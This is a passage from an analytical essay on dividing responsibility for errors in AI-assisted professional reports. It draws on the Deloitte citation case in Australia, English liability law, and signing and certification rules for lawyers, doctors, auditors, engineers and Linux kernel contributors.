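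Kiener replies that responsibility is not a pie, which is easier to accept once we separate the duties. The firm has a duty to allow ten hours for comparing claims with sources, and the supervisor has a duty to use them. If the firm allows only ten minutes, it has broken its duty completely, and nothing the supervisor does afterwards reduces that breach. Even people with the same duty can each fail completely. If two nurses must both check a dose and neither does, it would be strange to say that each half-failed.

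English law treats compensation similarly. When two parties negligently cause the same indivisible loss, the victim can normally recover all of it from either one. Whoever pays can then claim a contribution from the other. Splitting the loss therefore doesn't reduce what the victim receives, unless the victim has to pursue someone who can't pay.

This addresses the worry about diluted responsibility better than the worry about attention. People may still be less careful when they know somebody else is checking, even if philosophers tell them they remain fully responsible. A firm can limit this by writing down who does what before the work starts. "The analyst looks up all 40 references by Tuesday" is a better rule than "Everyone is responsible for quality" because it specifies who must do what, and by when.

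In the lecture, Vos also predicted that a judge presented with 1,000 decisions will end up approving the AI's recommendations because of economic and time pressure. Lawyers are in a different situation, since they can look up a doubtful case in minutes. But if pressure does make approval inevitable, it is hard to blame only the person who approved and not whoever applied the pressure.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

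A case from 2025 shows how hard it can be to find out who did what. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pauses in their payments. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed errors in the final report, dated 4 July 2025. According to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025), the report contained a dozen references to two non-existent works by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

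Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include a journalist's enquiry of 22 August about these and other references. One of the others had the faults of both reference 12 and reference 31. It cited a real article by Terry Carney, with the right journal and volume but the wrong title. The report used it to support a point about software architecture, but according to the enquiry, the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

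In a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte explained how the errors arose. The client had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. But at the end of the project, the team also used generative AI for two "publishing related tasks": shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations from a full list of sources. Everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking output against source materials. Someone reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

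So these errors seem to have entered during what looked like clerical work, after the analysis was finished. A reviewer who has already checked the sources may see no reason to check them again after a change in punctuation. If the agent in the laboratory case reformats the references on the last afternoon, the supervisor needs to know that too.

What Deloitte admitted depended on the date and the audience:

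- **The role of AI.** The September letter told the Department of Finance that AI tools had produced inaccurate citations, and that the client had been told the cause. The client replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never attributed them to AI. Tadros and Karp later reported, from an unnamed source, that an internal review had blamed human error and drawn no conclusion about whether staff had misused AI.
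- **The review.** In September, Deloitte described a review that followed its training and policies but missed some errors. In October, its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter published as Deloitte (2025) and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".
- **The findings.** Deloitte corrected the citations and the case summary but maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The client made no changes to the recommendations either.

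The corrected report gave readers an incomplete account. Deloitte's letter listing the changes mentions a new passage about the AI tool for code analysis, which the client had approved, but not the tools that had handled the citations. Rudge read the new passage as a confession that AI had done the core analysis, and concluded that nobody could trust the recommendations. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that the false citations came from the formatting. If the corrected report had said so, Rudge might still have distrusted the recommendations, but would have had better information.

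The client asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the fee. It said that the payment depended on a report of professional quality and that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the instalment and kept the rest of the fee.

By December, the partner responsible for the report was leaving, according to amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of an Australian Financial Review story. The head of the client department, Natalie James, believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output but didn't know how many. Greens senator Barbara Pocock objected that removing "one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture.

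The evidence doesn't settle whether the partner was a moral crumple zone. A partner usually has far more power over deadlines and staffing than a safety driver has over a car, and Deloitte also apologised and repaid money in its own name. But its letters leave out how many hours the team had for the review, who decided to use AI on the citations, and whether the partner knew. Without those facts, an outsider can't tell whether Deloitte's response reached the people who caused the problem or only the people closest to it.

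The Department of Finance asked what Deloitte had done to make sure that similar errors had not gone undetected in its other work, and was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers (Bloomberg Law, *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse*, 2025). The government's web page for Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another round of corrections in February 2026. In October 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Western Australia wanted money back for a different report, on universities, that had fake references and wrong sums. A few bad reports don't show how often a firm of Deloitte's size makes such errors, but they are a reason to examine its procedures as well as its staff.

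The Nightly reported that James told senators her staff should not have to check a provider's footnotes. That seems right, because a client that has to repeat the consultant's checks pays for them twice.

### What English law expects of an employer

Few disputes about harm from AI have reached the English courts. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics that Vos chairs, published a Legal Statement on how existing law would probably apply. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which covers unintended harm. This guidance does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

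The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between businesses. The outcome for the hospital group would therefore depend largely on whether the firm had promised an accurate report or only reasonable care, and on any cap on damages. Where no contract applies, claimants usually sue for negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused a foreseeable loss.

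Under vicarious liability, an employer is often liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that this can't extend to an AI system, because one party can be vicariously liable only for a wrong committed by another legal person, and an AI isn't one. But if the analyst carelessly forwards invented references, the firm is liable as it would be for any other careless act by an employee.

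This leaves a gap when every employee was careful, for example when the specialist searches properly but still misses the study on late urgent results. The hospital group would then have to rely on the contract or show that the firm itself was careless, perhaps in choosing the agent.

Some duties are stricter because the party that owes them can't pass them to anyone else. Hospitals owe their patients such a duty, and employers owe their workers a safe system of work. The taskforce's example is an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

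An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work concerns injuries, but it is a useful model for what a consulting firm owes its reviewers. The firm probably doesn't owe its clients a duty of this kind. An employer that removes the guard from a machine can't defend itself by saying the worker should have been more careful. Similarly, a firm that gives a supervisor ten minutes to check 40 references has set up the work so that even careful people will fail.

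Professionals must also use reasonable skill and care, which a court judges by what a reasonable body of the profession would do. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, lists ways in which the taskforce thinks lawyers could fall short:

- using a system on client work without investigating it first
- not understanding the system well enough to explain why it helps the client
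- not telling the client about it
- putting confidential material into an insecure system
- not testing whether it suits the task
- passing on its output without review

In a large firm, most of these failures are beyond the signatory's control. A supervisor can review the output, but the firm buys the system, tests it and decides where the data goes. Telling the client that AI was used doesn't excuse poor work, so disclosing this in the report's methodology section would not protect the firm if nobody had looked up reference 12.

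The taskforce also thinks a professional could be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. Its examples include a solicitor who never suggests an AI tool to a client with a huge volume of documents to review, and a radiologist who doesn't use a system that could have detected a cancer. A&O Shearman wonders whether the choice between suitable tools should be left to the professional, and reads the radiologist example as suggesting that liability would arise mainly where the tool could have made a major difference.

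Banning AI is therefore not a completely safe option for employers. Some may require it for fear of being negligent without it, but the same standard of reasonable care applies to how staff use the tool. These firms could still be negligent if they allow staff no time to check the results.

With poor records, the firm could also lose a case it might otherwise have won. Mandagere notes that courts can judge a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's breach made the facts hard to prove. The taskforce suggests that this might apply where a professional should have recorded a decision about whether an output was reliable. If the firm can't show who opened reference 31, a judge might resolve the doubt in the hospital group's favour.

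English law can deal with some cases where several parties contributed to a harm. Normally, a claimant has to prove that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's breach. Where several breaches combined to cause one harm, it may be enough that each made a material contribution, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. Each party must still have breached a duty of care, so the rule doesn't help if the report failed because of five choices that were all reasonable.

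### The developer's share

A company that builds a general-purpose model faces less legal liability than one that sells a specialised product. The taskforce thinks the builder of a general model is unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that nobody had tested properly. But the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect.

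The harder an error is for users to detect, the more the developer seems to owe them, morally as well as legally, whether by preventing the error, warning about it or providing a log that shows it. If an agent invents reference 12, anyone can discover it in three minutes, and the developer can fairly expect users to check. If the agent opens the right evaluation but drops a crucial qualification while condensing its notes, the supervisor can't tell from the finished report. The developer, unlike the supervisor, can measure how often that happens.

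The hospital group would still struggle to sue the developer. Its loss from a bad merger would be mostly financial, and English courts rarely award compensation for purely financial loss in negligence unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. Here the developer has never heard of the hospital group. Strict liability for defective products wouldn't help either, since it generally covers software only as part of a physical product, and only for death, injury or damage to private property. (The European Union's new product liability rules extend to software.) The group would therefore claim from the firm, and the firm would check whether it could recover the money under its own contract with the developer. A&O Shearman warns that companies that build products on other companies' models may be in a "squeezed middle", liable to their customers but unable to recover the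 money from their suppliers. A consulting firm could be in a similar position.

More autonomous systems could change this. The taskforce, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless such acts were unforeseeable. Invented references are certainly foreseeable. But much would depend on the supervision that someone exercised or should have exercised, and in the laboratory case a person approved the report before it went out.

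Warnings can reduce the damages a developer pays. If a user ignores the instructions, or carries on after errors start to appear, a court can lower the damages for the user's own fault, though never to zero. Developers therefore have a reason to warn everyone that their models can make mistakes. Such a general warning is true but doesn't help a supervisor find them. A warning that the agent often loses citations when it summarises several documents at once would be much more useful, and would make it fairer to blame a supervisor who ignored it.

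Developers also owe users the improvements that take little work to make once and would save users much more work in total. If 1,000 firms each spend two hours a week looking up references, together they spend 2,000 hours. Building a link checker like the one Rao and colleagues tested into the product would save much of that time.

The taskforce suggests that a developer that has issued updates to deal with risks is more likely to have taken on a duty of care, which could make a cautious company reluctant to start issuing them. A&O Shearman thinks the danger of not updating will probably outweigh this concern, because leaving a known fault in place makes a claim more likely and could itself be a breach.

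However much the developer improves its AI, the work still needs someone who understands the client, because the developer can't know that the hospital group is rural or that its patients live two hours from the nearest city laboratory.

### Three workplaces

Suppose the laboratory report goes out citing a reference 12 that does not exist, attributing a false saving to reference 31, and omitting the study on late urgent results. Whatever the workplace, the firm would owe the hospital group an explanation and probably compensation, but how blame should fairly be divided inside the firm would depend on the workplace.

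| Workplace | Reference 12 | Reference 31 | Missing study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time, a specialist, power to refuse | Supervisor | Supervisor | Nobody, if the specialist searched properly |
| Two hours and no specialist | Supervisor | Mostly the firm | Mostly the firm |
| AI compulsory, enough time to check, no log | Supervisor | Supervisor | Mostly the firm |

In the first workplace, the firm allows 10 hours for comparing claims with sources and another 20 for a specialist. The supervisor skims the report in an hour and signs it. The firm has done its part, and the supervisor bears most of the blame for both bad references. The analyst bears some too, for tidying a draft without opening its sources.

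In the second case, two hours is just enough to look up 40 references at three minutes each, so a supervisor who doesn't look them up has no good excuse for reference 12. But comparing every claim with its source would take ten hours, so the managers who set the limit deserve most of the blame for reference 31 and for the study that nobody had been asked to find. The supervisor could have reduced their share further by stating in the report what they had not checked. If the firm had allowed only ten minutes, the supervisor could have looked up about three references, and the firm would deserve nearly all the blame.

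The third workplace requires staff to draft every report with the agent. The managers, not the supervisor, chose to rely on it, so they may share some of the blame. But the rule doesn't require the supervisor to believe what the agent writes, and ten hours is enough time to open both references.

The missing study is different because an analyst who knew the field might have found it while reading the literature before writing. The firm replaced that reading with an agent that may have found the study and dropped it, and without a log nobody can tell whether it did. The firm should answer for removing that chance to catch the omission, even if a specialist also searches and doesn't find the study.

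Requiring employees to use AI can also leave them too little time to check its work. A firm that expects the agent to save 55 hours of drafting may cut 55 hours from the budget, leaving nothing for the extra checks. If the analyst reports that the agent keeps losing citations and a manager says to carry on, the manager has knowingly accepted the risk on the client's behalf.

If an analyst instead uses the agent secretly in a firm that forbids it, the firm is probably still liable to the hospital group, since the analyst is doing the firm's work. Most of the blame inside the firm belongs to the analyst, who also hides from the supervisor a reason to check the work more closely. The firm's complaint against the analyst is weaker if it set a deadline that nobody could meet without AI.

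### What the employer must supply

Before a firm can fairly hold the supervisor to account for the report's reliability, it has to provide:

1. Hours that match the work. The firm should calculate them from the number of claims and references, and add more if the agent delivers 400 references when the plan assumed 40.
2. A full account of where AI was used, including for summaries, translation and the formatting of references.
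3. The prompt, the agent's log and access to the cited sources.
4. A tool that the firm has tested on similar work, with the results available to whoever reviews the output.
5. A specialist for any conclusion that the supervisor isn't competent to judge.
6. A written division of the checks, with a name beside each.
7. The power to refuse release without losing pay or promotion, and a rule that anyone who overrules the refusal signs in the supervisor's place.
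8. Protection from the cost of honest mistakes.

In 1957, the House of Lords confirmed that an English employer that pays for an employee's negligence can, in principle, recover the money from that employee. Employers very rarely do so, but a firm that wants people to sign off on work carefully and report their own errors should promise in writing not to, except in cases of deliberate wrongdoing.

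Some small firms can't do everything on the list. A two-person consultancy may have no specialist to call and no time to test its tools. It can still take on narrower work, such as summarising ten documents that the client supplies, and say plainly what it has not checked.

Where a firm supplies only part of the list, it seems fairest to hold the supervisor responsible only for the checks that the firm made possible. Whoever decided to do without the other checks should be named and held responsible for leaving them out. If a manager refuses to pay for a specialist, for example, the record should show that the manager refused, so that the hospital group knows to ask the manager rather than the supervisor why nobody looked for the missing study.

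## Signing and certifying: how professions attach responsibility to a named person

When the hospital group asks why nobody looked for the missing study, it will start with the person who signed the report. A signature identifies who will answer for the work. It can also certify that certain checks took place, and it exposes the signer to consequences if they didn't. Management consultants don't need a licence, so the firm can ask its supervisor to sign without deciding which checks the signature covers. Lawyers, doctors, auditors and engineers have professional rules about this, and some large software projects have written their own.

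### Guaranteeing the content or certifying a check

If a supervisor signs the statement "every source in this report exists" and one source is invented, the statement is false, however carefully the supervisor checked. "I looked up every source in this report" is false only if the supervisor skipped one. Many professional declarations use a weaker wording, "to the best of my knowledge, every source exists". A supervisor who had looked up nothing could sign that honestly, so lawyers' rules often require that knowledge to come from a reasonable inquiry.

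The wording of a supervisor's statement determines who bears the risk of an error that a proper check misses. A supervisor who guarantees the content bears that risk. If the supervisor certifies only the check, the client bears more of the risk but learns what the firm did, which a guarantee does not reveal.

A false guarantee that work is correct is easier to expose than a false claim to have checked it. Anyone can look up reference 12, but without a record the client will probably never know whether the supervisor looked it up.

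### Lawyers

The American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics opinion on generative AI, in July 2024. The opinion interprets the association's model rules, which most states have adapted, and covers all of a lawyer's work, whether or not they sign it. A lawyer who relies on AI output without an "appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may breach the duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate.

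The opinion describes a method, which is rare in professional guidance, but it lets the lawyer decide the size of the smaller set. If a tool makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of its summaries, a lawyer who tests 30 has a 55 per cent chance of seeing no serious mistakes.

State bars have since applied the same duties to AI agents. National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) describes an opinion that covers agents without creating new obligations. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that Oregon's bar answered "Yes, qualified" to the question of whether agents may deal with prospective clients on their own. A California State Bar committee wants to go further and write AI duties into the conduct rules, including those on competence and supervision (California Courts Newsroom, *California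 Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*, 2026).

Court rules are more specific because they apply to a signature on a particular document. New York, Florida and California all changed their rules in 2026, each with different wording.

Under New York's model rule, quoted in Pospis Law's *New York Courts’ New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), a person who signs a court paper certifies both that it has been reviewed and that it contains nothing fabricated. Lawyers must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" this, but they can choose how, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026). Mondaq's *New York’s Part 161* adds that in courts that adopt the model rule, the ordinary signature serves as the certificate, with no separate form. A New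 York State Senate bill, *NY S02698* (2025), would instead require lawyers to certify separately that a human had reviewed and verified AI-generated content.

The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) amended the rule on signatures from 15 June, so that anyone who signs a filing now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The signer also represents that there are good grounds for the document, but only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", a qualification the new clause lacks. Under a literal reading, a lawyer who looks up every case but makes an honest mistake in citing one has made a false representation. Judges can still consider the lawyer's care, because sanctions are discretionary and the signer has a right to be heard first.

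The amendment doesn't define "accurately cited". An invented case plainly breaks the rule. But a lawyer can give the right name, volume and page for a case that held the opposite of what the brief claims, much as reference 31 is a real evaluation that did not find the saving. Judges will have to decide whether such a citation counts as accurate.

A California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids any court filing from containing a citation that a lawyer responsible for submitting it has not "personally verified". The governor signed the law on 30 September, and it should take effect in January 2027. Earlier versions, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), had "personally read and verified". Without "read", a lawyer might comply by finding the case in a database without opening it, although a judge could take a stricter view. The final text also refers to "an attorney" where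 an earlier version had "the attorney", so several responsible lawyers can apparently divide up a long list of citations, but they can't leave the verification entirely to a paralegal or a program.

The same law forbids lawyers to "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes this as a ban on "fully handing over" core work such as drafting briefs. The operative clause doesn't include the word "fully" or mention drafting briefs, so a lawyer who has an AI agent draft a brief and then rewrites half of it will have to guess whether that counts as delegation.

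In California, a law firm is jointly responsible when its partners or employees break the rules on signed court filings, barring exceptional circumstances. A firm that gives its associates ten minutes to check a brief can therefore be held responsible along with them if they miss an invented case.

### Doctors

A doctor who signs a clinic note vouches that it records what happened in the consultation. AI scribes now draft many of these notes from the conversation. In its 2025 guidance on scribes, NHS England expects clinicians to review and correct the draft before it enters the patient's record, and largely lets them decide how.

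Checking a scribe's note is harder than looking up a reference, because the doctor often has only memory to compare it with. If the scribe writes that a patient denied having chest pain, a doctor who signs straight away will probably know whether the subject came up, but one who signs 20 notes at the end of the day may not. Keeping the recording until the doctor has signed would provide independent evidence, but would somewhat reduce the patient's privacy.

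In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI advice on diagnosis or treatment, and that a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to give a rationale. Explaining the choice requires more than review, because a doctor could review a recommendation carefully, find nothing wrong with it and still be unable to say why it suits the patient.

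The American Medical Association's policy is that if an organisation makes doctors use an AI system and this stops them from reducing the risk, whoever imposed the requirement should bear the liability. According to the Governor of California, the state has passed a law to ensure that doctors can use their own judgement when AI tools are involved in patient care. The law protects the freedom to disagree with the AI, which every signatory needs, but it doesn't give doctors more time to work out whether to disagree.

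### Auditors

An auditor's report gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fairly presented. In Britain, the partner who led the audit signs the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. In the United States, the firm signs, and since 2017 it has had to name the partner on a public form. Junior staff do most of the work, but American standards make the partner "responsible for the engagement and its performance". The partner can get help supervising the team but remains responsible.

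Auditors also have the strictest rules on records. An experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it found and how it reached its conclusions. The file must also show who did and who reviewed each piece of work, and when. If the laboratory report came with a file like this, the hospital group could find out who had opened reference 31. The standards leave the hardest question, how much evidence is enough, to the auditor's judgement.

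Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on AI in June 2025, with a worked example and advice on what to document. In a review released at the same time, it found that the six largest firms had procedures for approving automated tools but did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality.

A professional can approve AI work before release only if the AI hasn't already acted on it. Ojeda (2026), in *When AI Starts Taking Action*, tells tax and accounting professionals that assistance, delegation and autonomous execution need different kinds of accountability. An accountant can review a tax return that an AI has drafted, but signing it after an agent has filed it can't stop an error from being submitted. AI can check a financial adviser's files for completeness at very low cost, but Netting (2026), in *Why low-cost AI still needs a human at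 the helm*, warns that no insurer will accept "AI checked it" as a defence.

### Engineers

An American engineer who seals a drawing certifies that they had "responsible charge" of the work. The model law that state licensing boards draw on defines this as "direct control and personal supervision". The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that the engineer must take part while the design is developing, and that looking over drawings other people have finished is not enough. By that test, the supervisor in the laboratory case could not sign the report, because they first see it when it is complete.

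In 2024, the society's ethics board considered the case of an engineer who had used AI-assisted drafting tools to prepare plans for groundwater infrastructure, then sealed the plans after only a cursory review. They had misaligned dimensions and lacked required safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge, though it did not object to the tools as such.

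Engineers learned long before AI that stamping work without checking it can kill people. In 1981, two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. A steel fabricator had proposed changing the rods that held them up, and the change doubled the load on a crucial connection. The engineering firm stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed, but nobody there had calculated the new load. Missouri revoked the licences of both the project engineer and the engineer whose seal was on the structural plans.

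Responsible charge seems the best of these standards for catching a wrong question or a weak inference, since the signer is there when people choose the assumptions, but it also takes the most work. It doesn't specify how closely an engineer has to follow an agent that tries 400 designs overnight, so a board would have to judge whether choosing the criteria and examining the best few designs is enough.

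### Programmers

Anyone who submits a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, adds a line that reads "Signed-off-by", followed by their name. By adding it, they certify under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit the code under an open-source licence, but not that the code works. The project adopted the certificate in 2004 amid a legal dispute over who owned parts of the code.

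Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally certify the code's origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that these rules arrived with Linux 7.0 and explains this certification as a way to keep a human accountable for every change.

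When an AI assistant finds a bug that isn't trivial, the kernel's procedure requires it to try to build a "reproducer", a test that makes the fault appear, and to stop if the bug turns out not to be real. It must then write a fix, build it, confirm that it works and state explicitly anything it couldn't test. The assistant may never send anything itself, so a person always decides whether to submit the result.

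A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, can run a reproducer and see the fault without having to trust the signer. The nearest equivalent in a consulting report is an exact quotation with a page number, which the client can look up.

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors "to understand and to be able to defend everything you submit". If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review. Contributors should expect scrutiny of a submission "in proportion to how much of it was generated". This puts the burden of checking on the person who saved time by using the tool, whereas the consulting firm's client has no comparable way to return a dubious report unread.

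QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, uses the same certificate as the kernel. The kernel project lets contributors decide whether they can truthfully sign it, but QEMU's developers doubt that anyone who has used AI tools can. In June 2025, they decided to decline contributions believed to include AI-generated content, arguing that its copyright status is unclear and contributors therefore can't honestly certify where it came from. Careful review doesn't resolve this, because someone can check every line of a function, confirm that it works and still not know whether the model copied it. The ban is hard to enforce because it depends on contributors admitting that they used AI.

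### Old duties with few new methods

| Signer | What they vouch for | Checking specified | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, New York model rule | They reviewed the paper and nothing in it is fabricated | A careful, independent review | How to review |
| Lawyer or party, Florida | The authorities exist and are accurately cited | Reading the document | How to confirm the citations |
| Lawyer, California | A responsible lawyer verified every citation | Personal verification | What counts as verifying |
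| Doctor | The note is accurate; the advice has a rationale | Review before signing | How to test the draft |
| Audit partner | The evidence supports the opinion | Supervision and a documented review | How much evidence is enough |
| Engineer | They had direct control of the work | Involvement during the design | How closely to follow each step |
| Kernel contributor | They may submit the code and take full responsibility for it | Review of all AI-generated code; tests for AI-found bugs | How deep the review goes |

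Most of these duties predate generative AI, as several of the people who restated them acknowledge. In *Documentation*, the note introducing the kernel's guidelines, Hansen wrote that they contain "fundamentally no new or unique rules". New York's courts explain their policy by saying that lawyers' duties "already apply to all submissions", as quoted in Bad Faith's *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice*. NYSBA's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* points out that a New York lawyer's signature already certified a belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

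Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, considers the new court rules redundant. Lawyers have always had to read what they sign, and briefs contained wrong citations long before AI. Black thinks the problem is competence and would rather educate lawyers and penalise negligent ones under the existing rules.

The existing rules weren't enough by themselves. UNC Law Library cites a database that had recorded 1,058 American cases of improper AI use in court filings by the start of June 2026. Lawyers were responsible in about 40 per cent of them, although signing a filing already obliged them to check it. The new rules mostly repeat that duty, so lawyers who didn't look up their cases before may not start now.

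Florida's rule probably adds most for the other 60 per cent, who represent themselves. They have no professional training and may not know that an AI can invent a case, so an explicit sentence above the signature could alert them. The rule also replaced differing local orders, and the Supreme Court of Florida barred lower courts from adding their own AI certificates.

The consulting firm could borrow different wording for each kind of error in the laboratory report. It can guarantee that all 40 sources exist, as a Florida signer would, because looking them up gives a nearly certain answer. It is fairer to certify only that someone checked whether each source supports its claim, and the supervisor might name the person who did so. The specialist should likewise certify which databases they searched for missing studies, and when. The inference from two city hospitals to a rural group needs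 something closer to responsible charge, with a specialist involved before the agent starts.

### When signing becomes a ritual

AI makes drafting much faster than reviewing, so the same signatory may have many more documents to review. The objection is that people will then sign out of habit, even when nobody has read the work.

Signing without checking can become routine even without AI, as American mortgage lenders showed. To repossess a home, a lender often had to file an affidavit in which an employee swore to have personal knowledge of the loan. In testimony that became widely known in 2010, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage described signing about 10,000 documents a month, roughly one for every minute of working time. He had not checked most of what they stated, even though swearing falsely carried the risk of a perjury charge.

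Yet the signatures gave homeowners' lawyers somebody to question under oath, which was how the practice came to light. Signing as a ritual therefore leaves a person to answer for the work and face consequences, but it destroys the assurance that somebody checked, which is usually what the client is paying for.

Evidence on whether signing makes people more careful is mixed. In 2013, Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found signs of better audits, and higher fees, after Britain began requiring audit partners to sign in their own names. Research on the American rule, which requires firms to name the partner on a form, has found little effect, though this is a weaker measure than a personal signature. A much-cited 2012 paper reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in. The same researchers could not repeat the result in a larger study, and the journal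 retracted the paper in 2021 over fabricated data. It would be unwise to rely on signing to keep a supervisor alert.

One remedy is to require a record of the review. Auditors already keep one, and kernel contributors who follow the guidelines describe their tools, prompts and tests. But filling in a record can also become a ritual, since a person can tick 40 boxes in less than a minute and an agent could do the same. A useful record contains something hard to supply without doing the check, such as the sentence in the evaluation that contradicts the 20 per cent saving, or the correction the supervisor made as a result. A reader can also test such an entry by opening the source.

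Another remedy is to limit how much one person may sign. The Linux kernel's networking developers accept at most 15 patches in each set of changes, a limit they refined in January 2026, so that reviewers don't receive too much work at once. In cervical screening, the limit applies to the reviewers themselves. In 1987, newspapers revealed that some American laboratories were rushing technicians through far more slides than they could examine properly. Federal rules now allow each technician at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and laboratories must set a lower limit for anyone who needs one.

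A supervisor checking references, like a technician reading slides, looks for rare faults in material that is nearly always fine. If comparing a report's 40 claims with their sources takes ten hours, a supervisor with 30 hours a week for reviewing can sign three reports a week. The firm should limit the number of claims a supervisor signs for each week rather than the number of reports, or its staff will meet the limit by writing longer reports. A limit gives up part of the time the AI saved, but if a firm sells 30 reports and properly reviews only three, its clients bear the risk of errors in the rest.

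The screening rules also require laboratories to re-examine a sample of at least 10 per cent of the slides that technicians pass as negative. Opening ten of a report's references is a poor way to find two bad ones, but sampling is much better at exposing a reviewer's habits. Suppose a supervisor signs 30 reports and skips the checks on half of them. An auditor who picks three at random has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one unchecked report.

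The auditor still has to recognise an unchecked report. At the 2 per cent fabrication rate used earlier, more than half of unchecked reports will contain a fabrication, which the auditor will often find. If the rate falls to 0.1 per cent, only 4 per cent will contain one, so most unchecked reports will look exactly like checked ones. As models improve, auditors will learn less from looking for errors and will have to examine the record of the review instead.

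Audit firms have named partners, detailed files and outside inspections, but their signatures still aren't fully reliable. In 2024, the American audit regulator found that in 39 per cent of the audits it inspected, the firm had signed without enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46 per cent the year before. The regulator deliberately picks riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, and the accounts themselves may still have been right. These figures are public because the regulator inspects the firms and publishes the results. A hospital group that receives a signed report from a consulting firm has no comparable figure, because the firm inspects its own work and keeps the results private.

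## Telling readers that AI was used

The consulting firm keeps its inspection results private, but it could still tell the hospital group that an AI agent drafted the laboratory report. This would be disclosure, which means telling readers or an authority that someone used AI, and for what. Disclosure is separate from accountability, which obliges the writer to answer for the work, and the firm could offer either without the other. If the cover reads "Produced with AI, may contain errors" and nobody signs the report, the hospital group knows about the agent but has nobody to answer a complaint. If the supervisor signs but the report never mentions the agent, the group can question the supervisor but doesn't know to look for invented references.

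Courts combine disclosure of AI use and promises of accuracy in different ways. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report from the Civil Justice Council, an official body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, gives several examples. In the Northern District of Texas, lawyers who prepare a brief with generative AI must say so on the first page, but the notice contains no promise about accuracy. Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania requires lawyers to disclose AI use, identify the tool and the passages, and certify that they have verified every citation. Singapore's courts don't require advance notice, but they may ask people who used AI to declare that they followed the court's guidance. Under New York's model rule on signatures, the signer vouches that nothing is fabricated but need not mention AI. ICMJE wants medical authors both to disclose AI use and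 to answer for what they submit.

### Reasons for and against

Readers who know that AI was used can adjust how far they trust a text and look for the errors that AI tends to make. Disclosure also helps opponents in a dispute. A barrister has to know that an expert used a model before asking what the expert typed into it and whether the expert would have reached the same view without it. Disclosure also helps people trace errors later. If a developer announces that one version of its agent often dropped qualifications from long documents, the hospital group can tell whether its report is at risk only if it knows which agent the firm used.

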